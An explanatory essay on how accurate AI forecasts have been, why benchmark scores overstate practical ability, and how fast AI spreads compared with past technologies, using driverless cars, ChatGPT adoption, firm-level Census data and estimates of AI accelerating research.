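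Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expect an AI company to be able to replace all its human researchers with AI in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

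The five months refer to a single quantity that is hard to measure, so they don't show that the scenario as a whole is now ahead of schedule. In February, its authors gave a closely related quantity, AI's contribution to software research, a very low grade. One of them explains on Second Thoughts that they did so mostly because they had revised their estimate of how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario.

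METR's estimate is also uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered any acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times possible, and that Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR found most useful. The scores may exaggerate the real improvement because they come from tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's employees said they were working up to 12 times as fast with the newest model, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. A real acceleration seems likely, since even the bottom of METR's range is above 1. But forecasters who move their dates by years because of one partly redacted report may have to move them again.

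### Why the same progress looks both fast and slow

Forecasters' expectations differ so much that the same result can surprise some and disappoint others. In May 2026, Mythos's horizon was about three hours, almost what the panel's experts expected by December. A version of the *AI 2027* team's model that followed the scenario's dates projected that the same horizon would reach about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of the year. Growing from three hours to 120 would take more than five doublings in under eight months, or one every six or seven weeks.

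The FrontierMath forecasts differ in the same way. The people who answered AI Digest's survey around the end of 2024 forecast the December 2025 score almost exactly. Todd made his forecast months later, with more information, but forecast a lower score for the end of 2026 than they had for the end of 2025. He was still more optimistic than most of his panel.

How accurate the forecasts look also depends on whose are counted. Todd thinks leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the most prominent public predictions, found that only one of the five settled so far had come true. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast that an AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's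 that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

Todd and the ledger can both be right. A forecast of six months that takes 18 is late by only a year, but the 30% rule would have allowed a delay of less than two months. Company leaders have missed by fewer years than the researchers who expected a Millennium problem to be solved in 2054, but often by more as a share of the time they forecast. The ledger is also small, and famous predictions are a biased sample.

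People who don't forecast for a living also see only some of the progress. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) reports that METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that AI can complete half the time, rose from 41 minutes to almost three hours during 2025. Over the same period, OpenAI found that its improvements made little difference to the average user. Older models could already answer most of the questions people asked, and the gains were mainly in coding tools, which most people never use.

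Dates for human-level AI are harder to judge, because nobody can score them yet. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports how the date by which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans changed between surveys:

| Survey | 50% date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
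| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

By contrast, forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved later. In August 2025, the median forecast for "weakly general AI" was April 2027, 20 months ahead. By July 2026, it was August 2028, 25 months ahead. The question requires a single system to pass a particular set of tests, so the forecast date can move later even while scores on other tests rise faster than expected.

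Neither change shows that the new dates are more accurate. The surveyed researchers also gave a 50% chance of automating every occupation by 2098, 56 years after the equivalent date for machines that can do every task. The survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. If rewording a question can move the answer by half a century, a five-year shift between surveys is weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

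Ajeya Cotra's formal model pointed to human-level AI in the 2050s. In a later discussion on Astral Codex Ten, the blog's author says he thinks the model was mostly sound but used too low a figure for how quickly AI methods become more efficient, taken from the only study available at the time. Others in the discussion suspect that she would have adjusted some other number if the result had looked too extreme. The uncertain efficiency figure alone was enough to move her forecast by many years, though the forecast may still turn out to be right.

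### Why a benchmark result is closer to a prototype

A record benchmark score, like a prototype, usually shows only that something can be done. The model has solved some share of a chosen set of problems that have clear instructions and answers a computer can check.

Reliability is the most obvious gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. If the model had been equally likely to fail in every minute of work, the horizon at 80% would have been about 93 minutes. It was probably much shorter because the model also failed a fair number of short tasks. Someone who needs the work done correctly four times out of five therefore has to give the model tasks about a tenth as long as the headline figure.

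The test problems are also tidier than real work. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks give quick, clear feedback and rarely require doing several things at once, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. They took longer with the tools, although the underlying models did well on programming benchmarks. Newer models may well have reversed that result, but it shows that a model can score well on benchmarks without helping programmers work faster.

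High benchmark scores do sometimes seem to reflect practical ability, as in forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes superforecasters who expected AI to do well on a benchmark of forecasting questions but thought this would mean little in practice because the test's design favoured AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an analysis in July 2026 suggested that AI had matched superforecasters on a changing set of questions. In September, an AI beat hundreds of entrants to win the Metaculus Cup, a live contest in predicting future events, which is much closer to real use than a benchmark.

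Mathematics is another exception. A correct proof of an open problem is a finished product, no matter how many failed attempts came before it. In most jobs, failures matter because someone has to find and fix them.

### Do market lags help to date a capability?

The lags start from a prototype, so we probably can't use them to predict when a prototype of something like molecular nanotechnology will appear. Most of what delays a product, such as a high price or a missing network, doesn't stop a laboratory from demonstrating it once.

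Someone might still use the lags to estimate how long a capability takes to go from a crude version to a strong one. We can test this with the lognormal curve from the worked example, with its median of 12.5 years:

| Capability | From | To | Years | Share of lags on the curve at least this extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | first programs to play a full game (about 1958) | beating the champion (1997) | 39 | slowest 5% |
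| FrontierMath | 2% (late 2024) | 94% (September 2026) | under 2 | fastest 0.5% |

Chess took longer than almost any product on the curve, and mathematics took less time. A forecaster who used the curve in 1958 would have expected success at chess far too soon, and one who used it in 2024 would have expected success at mathematics far too late. Extending the trend in test scores would have worked better for mathematics, but for chess there was hardly a trend to extend. These two cases were hand-picked, so they can't prove that the curve is useless, and it fits very fast inventions poorly anyway.

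The case for using market lags is strongest when the forecaster defines an AI capability as a commercial product. The Forecasting Research Institute defines artificial general intelligence as a system that is commercially available, outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. A forecast of such a system has to include the years spent making a demonstration cheap and reliable, which are some of the same years that the market studies measured. The institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for this kind of AI, assuming it arrives before 2100. That date looks less strange given how much the definition requires.

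Sales can also affect when later capabilities arrive, because AI companies use income and investment to pay for the computers that train the next model. If businesses were slow to buy AI, investors might stop paying for larger models. In the discussion of Cotra's model, the blog's author guesses that a collapse in investment would slow progress by only a year or two, because companies such as Google could continue with their own money. Another participant replies that nobody would then build the new chip factories that the forecasts rely on. If so, the delay would be longer, but we couldn't estimate it from the average time that past inventions took to reach the market.

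It is usually better to forecast separately when AI will be able to do a job and when it will be doing that job. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034, and a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of them less than ten years later. How long past inventions took to reach the mass market is evidence about the second forecast, but it is evidence about the first only if the capability is defined to include a price, a failure rate or a date of sale.

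## From an AI capability to its wide use

Once an AI system can do a task, past lags are a good guide to how quickly some of its uses will spread, but a poor guide for others. People can use a chatbot on phones they already own, so it can skip most of the years it took to build factories and networks for earlier products and bring their prices down. Driverless cars can't skip those years, and AI that requires a company to change how it works has also spread slowly so far. Some people expect AI to take decades to spread and others expect it to take a few years, often because they have different uses in mind, but they also disagree on points that better evidence could settle.

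### The case for decades

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), separates four periods that he thinks people confuse. A research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, while hype can build in months. Going from a well-engineered product to mass adoption takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware. Reshaping an economy takes over 50 years of continuous large-scale use, as it did for electricity in homes. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, similarly places AI in the first five years of a 50-year process.

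Brooks accepts that copying software costs nothing, but says some businesses wait to see how others fare with a new program, and some just don't want to change how they work. His main example is Linux, a free operating system released in 1991, which Microsoft adopted only in 2012. Microsoft's adoption is a poor end point for measuring the delay, because the company sold a competing system and so had more reason than almost anyone to adopt Linux late.

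In a post from January 2018, Brooks gives a better example. By 1996 engineers had defined IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet, because the old one would soon run out of addresses. At the end of 2017 IPv6 carried between 2% and 20% of traffic, depending on the kind. Brooks admits that his rules of thumb would have predicted universal use by about 2010. There was no technical obstacle, so the case shows that people can delay adopting ready and useful software for decades. But unlike a chatbot, which is useful to its first user, IPv6 does little for a network that switches before others do.

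Brooks overstated the case when he told a reader who asked whether these cycles were getting shorter that there was no reason to think "this time is different". American household goods took off sooner after the Second World War than before it, although there is no good evidence that prototypes now reach mass production faster. Brooks also chose his own examples, so his 20 years is an experienced engineer's rule of thumb rather than a measured average.

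Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give a more detailed theory in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They don't expect AI research to stall, but they argue that a new capability has to pass through further stages before it affects the economy: a developer builds a product around it, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model doesn't remove the limits on later stages. In slides of the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

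A newsletter guide to the essay "AI as Normal Technology" warns that "deployment is not diffusion". Deployment here means making a capability available, and diffusion means people actually using it. The deployment forecasts discussed so far are predictions of diffusion in this sense. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained OpenAI's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Similarly, 12% of American doctors in a 2024 survey said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

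The figure for thinking models supports their case less than it seems to. They themselves report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model for the user. Much of the delay probably came from having to pick the right model from a menu, an obstacle OpenAI removed in a single release. The evidence about doctors is stronger, because malpractice law and professional rules give doctors reasons for caution that a software update can't remove.

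Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that earlier software has already sped up much of what computers can easily speed up. Tasks that are still slow are often slow for other reasons. American air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved knows the drawbacks. In fields such as law, the gains from AI may cancel out, because neither side in a lawsuit is better off if both can produce twice as many documents.

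Their theory is hard to score. They say the world in 2027 will be much like 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think too much depends on political choices. Their phrase "over decades" comes with no threshold or probability. They do say that AI that can improve itself would make them doubt the whole thesis.

### The driverless car

The driverless car is a good test of these claims because it has been through nearly every stage. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself, with people aboard, for 20 kilometres along a public freeway at 90 kilometres an hour. In 2012 Brooks rode in one of Google's cars onto a Californian highway and back. Google's project became the company Waymo, which began sending cars with nobody inside onto public roads in Phoenix in late 2017 and opened fully driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020.

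| Stage | Event | Year | Years since 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | van drives itself on a freeway | 1987 | 0 |
| Improved prototype | cars with nobody inside on public roads | 2017 | 30 |
| First sale | driverless rides open to the public in Phoenix | 2020 | 33 |
| Possible take-off | 50,000 paid rides a week | 2024 | 37 |
| Latest position | over 500,000 paid rides a week | 2026 | 39 |
| Mass market | not yet reached | – | – |

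The lag to first sale is 33 years if Dickmanns's van counts as the prototype, but three years if the prototype is the empty car of 2017. The van showed that a computer could steer at speed, but a taxi also has to handle junctions, pedestrians and passengers. Brooks complains that researchers spent the next thirty years almost entirely on the driving and hardly thought about how to pick people up and drop them off. Ortt's average of 10 to 12.5 years would have given a date more than twenty years too early if counted from the van, and at least seven years too late if counted from the 2017 car.

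Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

| Forecast | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars by 2017 (Brin) | 2012 | invited riders in 2017, with a safety driver; the general public in 2020 |
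| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities no earlier than 2025 (Brooks) | 2018 | about ten cities by March 2026 |
| Over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 (Musk) | 2019 | none that year |
| 1 million Waymo rides a week by the end of 2026 (Waymo) | 2025 | "over half a million" in mid-November 2026 |

Brooks did best, but a "no earlier than" forecast is easy to get right because it fails only if the technology arrives early. He also expected the cars to have human drivers at other times of day, which Waymo's don't. His next forecast is that 50 of the 100 biggest cities will have such a service no earlier than 2028. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo is in 15 markets, so that forecast looks likely to be right too.

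Waymo's promise was much more careful than Musk's. Its *2025 year in review* (2025) said the company was on a path to 1 million rides a week by the end of 2026. Sacra, a research firm, puts Waymo's weekly rides at about 200,000 in early 2025 and 450,000 that December, so the company was promising little more than another year of the same growth. Growth was faster over a longer period. *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh) reports a rise from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, a doubling about every six and a half months. At that pace, weekly rides would have passed 1.1 million by mid-November 2026.

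Instead, the published number stayed the same. FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026* notes that Waymo's parent company gave no weekly figure in July or October, and that a spokesperson said "over half a million" on 17 November. The true number is probably somewhat higher. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses California Public Utilities Commission data to estimate that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites a Bloomberg count implying that roughly 57% of Waymo's cars were in San Francisco and Los Angeles. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total was about 630,000 a week. Waymo would still have had to increase its weekly rides by more than half in three months to keep its promise.

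Between the second and third quarters, Waymo's cars in California drove 18% more miles but gave 3% fewer rides, and 47.9% of the miles had no passenger, so a shortage of cars doesn't seem to have been the problem there. Hubbard thinks the fleet may have grown faster than demand, and that a pause in freeway trips, which lasted until late July, also reduced rides.

Waymo then had trouble on freeways again. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November. The next day one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere. This left the leading American company without freeway service 39 years after Dickmanns's freeway demonstration.

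The California Department of Motor Vehicles imposed the freeway ban because Waymo's cars kept driving into construction zones where people were working, though Waymo said nobody was hurt there. The company's average safety record was improving at the time. Its collisions in California had fallen to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest of the seven quarters for which the utilities commission has published comparable data. Someone extending the trend in average reliability wouldn't have predicted the ban.

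The cars also still need help from Waymo's remote staff, who assisted them 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. That rate didn't improve between the two quarters. A family that drove one 12,000 miles a year would need help about once a week. Waymo can pay a team to provide it, but a car maker selling to millions of households would find that much harder.

Brooks is right that the scale is still tiny, and it is smaller than one of his figures suggests. Bloomberg counted just over 1,200 Waymo vehicles in the San Francisco area. Brooks says the company is licensed to operate about 4,000 in San Francisco, but that is roughly the size of its whole American fleet. FutureSearch estimates that the fleet drives 6 million miles a week. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for roughly one mile in 10,000. Brooks said in 2018 that the real test would be whether the owners of driverless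 taxis made money. Waymo was still relying heavily on investors in February 2026, when it raised $16 billion and Sacra estimated its revenue at $355 million a year.

### Why chatbots spread faster

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion, about one in seven people in the world, less than four years after launch. Mobile phones took 17 years from first sale to reach half of American adults.

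Most of what usually delays a working prototype hardly affected ChatGPT. Users already had a phone or computer and an internet connection. Video calling, too, spread only once people owned the equipment. ChatGPT's basic version was free, and it worked just as well for someone whose friends didn't use it. OpenAI didn't need to build a factory or ship anything.

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds it very plausible that people have adopted AI faster than almost any other technology in history, although it is unclear how much the average person's use has grown. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, and object to a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, far sooner than Facebook or Netflix. They point out that social networks are of little use until friends join, and that Netflix charged a subscription. They also say that ChatGPT's growth then slowed, and that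 it had only 200 million users a year later.

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the chart is fair, but the slowdown didn't last. ChatGPT has twelve times as many weekly users as it did in 2023, so curious early adopters can't explain most of its growth. Their other argument has held up better. They accept that companies can now offer a new capability to millions of people at once, but say this removes only one of several steps, so it probably makes diffusion only slightly faster. That seems to underestimate the effect on casual use by individuals, where the other steps are short, but it may be right for a hospital.

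How long adoption takes depends on the starting point here too. Brooks traces the language models behind ChatGPT back through about sixty years of research on artificial neurons. ChatGPT is one of the fastest products ever to reach wide use if the count starts at its release, but one of the slowest if it starts with the first artificial neurons. For a system that can already do the task, the time from release is the relevant measure, because the research needed to build it is already done.

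### Use and effect

A forecast of AI adoption depends heavily on whether it counts users or hours of use. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week counts as a weekly user. Narayanan's slides cite a 2024 survey which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week when averaged over all workers. Use has certainly grown since then.

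For businesses, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) gives two readings from the same Census question. About 18% of American firms used AI in November 2025, and 22% did in July 2026. On a logistic curve that levels off at 100%, this implies a speed constant *r* of about 0.38 a year:

| | *r* | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone, US households | 0.07 | 66 |
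| Colour television, US households | 0.23 | 19 |
| AI, US firms | 0.38 | 12 |
| Average of 31 household products | 0.48 | 9 |

By this measure, AI is spreading among firms faster than colour television spread among homes, but not unusually fast for a modern product. If the curve holds, half of firms will use AI by about the end of 2029. Because the two readings are rounded to whole percentages, the date on the same curve could be anywhere from early 2029 to early 2031. Nobody knows yet whether the curve will level off at 100%. The measure also treats a firm with one employee using a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI.

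Heavy use of AI can also have only a modest effect on what a business produces. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang on programmers. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

A simple formula shows how both figures can be true. Suppose coding makes up a share *s* of the work behind a release, and AI makes coding *k* times as fast while the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then goes 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*) times as fast. If *k* is 2.8 and coding is about 36% of the work, the job goes 1.3 times as fast. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, releases would rise by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and fix it. The real numbers won't fit the formula exactly, since writing more code isn't the same as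 finishing it faster. But the speed-up is limited in this way for any job in which AI does only one part, until AI can do the other parts too.

Economists who expect the economic benefits of AI to come slowly reason similarly about whole countries. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises a paper by Charles Jones, who expects AI to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term, even though he calls it probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and accepts that it will keep improving very quickly.

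The usual precedent is the electric motor. Many factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one but kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work. The economist Paul Krugman says that studying electrification helped economists predict the delayed payoff from computers. He also warns that the productivity boom from computers ended disappointingly early. The payoff from a new technology may therefore be small as well as late.

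### Does AI speed up its own adoption?

An AI system might help to redesign the office that adopts it, which electric motors couldn't do for factories. It could write the code that connects it to a company's old software, draft the new procedures and train the staff. If so, the lags of earlier products are too long to use as estimates for AI, and they become less relevant as models improve. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that effects may arrive gradually at first but says this doesn't put AI in the same class as past technologies.

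Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* says the two sides differ on how much AI progress depends on feedback from real use. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers need to see how one generation of AI performs in real use before they can build a much better one, so the slow spread of each generation delays the next. Others think an AI that became extremely good at a task like programming would have general skills it could apply elsewhere with little feedback.

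AI companies still rely on people for this work. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that OpenAI sends its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and works directly with farmers on advice about spraying. Suppliers of complicated products have long worked this way. OpenAI would have little need to do so if its models could do the installation, but this is only one company's practice, and it could change quickly.

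The best evidence on whether AI speeds up its own adoption would be the number of hours of human help each new customer needs before it uses the system routinely. If AI does speed up adoption, those hours should fall with each generation of models, and faster than for ordinary business software. A supplier could test this by having an AI system handle the installation for a random half of its new customers and sending engineers to the rest.

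The Census figures can be used for a cruder test. If *r* is constant, the odds that a firm uses AI grow by the same factor every year, and the share of firms using it would be about 29% in July 2027, or between 27% and 32% allowing for rounding. A share of 35% would mean that adoption had sped up, but it wouldn't prove that AI was the reason, because lower prices or an easier product could have the same effect. A share of 29% would be evidence against AI already making much difference to how fast firms adopt it.

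### Computing power as the factory

Brooks says that software can go from one machine to thousands without much of a supply chain "if the machines already exist". The machines needed to run an AI model may not exist yet. Anyone with the file can copy a model for almost nothing, but every copy needs chips and electricity to run, and companies have to build the data centres first.

How much this matters depends on the task. In May 2026 Google said that a team of AI agents had built an operating system. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticise Google for not releasing the code or the instructions, but credit it for publishing the cost. The agents processed 2.6 billion tokens, the chunks of text that language models work with, which cost $916.92. If a short chatbot answer takes 500 tokens, the job used as many tokens as about 5 million answers.

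If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users ordered one job of that size a year, the annual bill would be about $1.1 trillion. Hardly anyone needs an operating system, and prices have been falling. If they halved every year, the same jobs would cost about $34 billion after five years. Still, answers to questions could reach a billion people quickly because each takes little computing, while long jobs may not spread as widely until there are more computers. A forecaster should therefore ask how much computing a single use takes before assuming that an AI product will spread like a chatbot.

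A data centre can run on kinds of power station that already exist, so the relevant delay is the time it takes to build a power station and connect it to the grid, which is a matter of years. The median lag of 43 years from laboratory to wide use for energy technologies doesn't apply here, because it measures how long a new way of generating electricity takes to spread.

Prices and spare capacity would show whether computing power is limiting the spread of AI. If it is, suppliers will ration their best models and prices will stop falling while customers wait. If chips are standing idle in data centres, customers are the cause of the delay. The limit can differ between products, so the evidence has to be about a particular one. Waymo's empty miles, for example, suggest that more cars wouldn't have brought it many more riders in California in the summer of 2026.

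### Effects before a mass market

Deployment forecasts assume that a technology matters once many people use it, but some capabilities can matter with only one user. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this for misuse, writing that a criminal who wants to break into a computer network doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. They argue that society should prepare by strengthening its defences, and that their case for slow effects on jobs still holds. Their position is consistent, but it means that past adoption lags can't tell us when this kind of harm could begin. The defenders are often hospitals and small firms, which do have to go through that slow adoption process.

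An AI company that uses its own model for research is another single user. It doesn't have to persuade a customer or wait for a regulator, and its staff know better than anyone what the model can do. The main evidence that this already matters is METR's review of Anthropic, which implied that AI had raised the pace of progress there to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. The estimate is very uncertain, but if that pace lasted, five years of progress at the earlier rate would take about three, even if no other business had bought the system.

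Narayanan and Kapoor think that faster research inside a laboratory won't lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on building and using powerful AI lie outside it. A company can run a million programming tests overnight, but it must wait five years to see how a treatment affects patients over that time. On this view, AI could improve quickly at programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and much more slowly at work that can only be tested in the outside world.

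Someone could test this by measuring each new model on jobs for which AI companies get little feedback, such as managing a building site, before any customer has used the model for that work. If the scores rise about as fast as they do in programming, progress doesn't have to wait for wide use. Progress does have to wait if the scores rise only after builders have used the previous model for a year or two.
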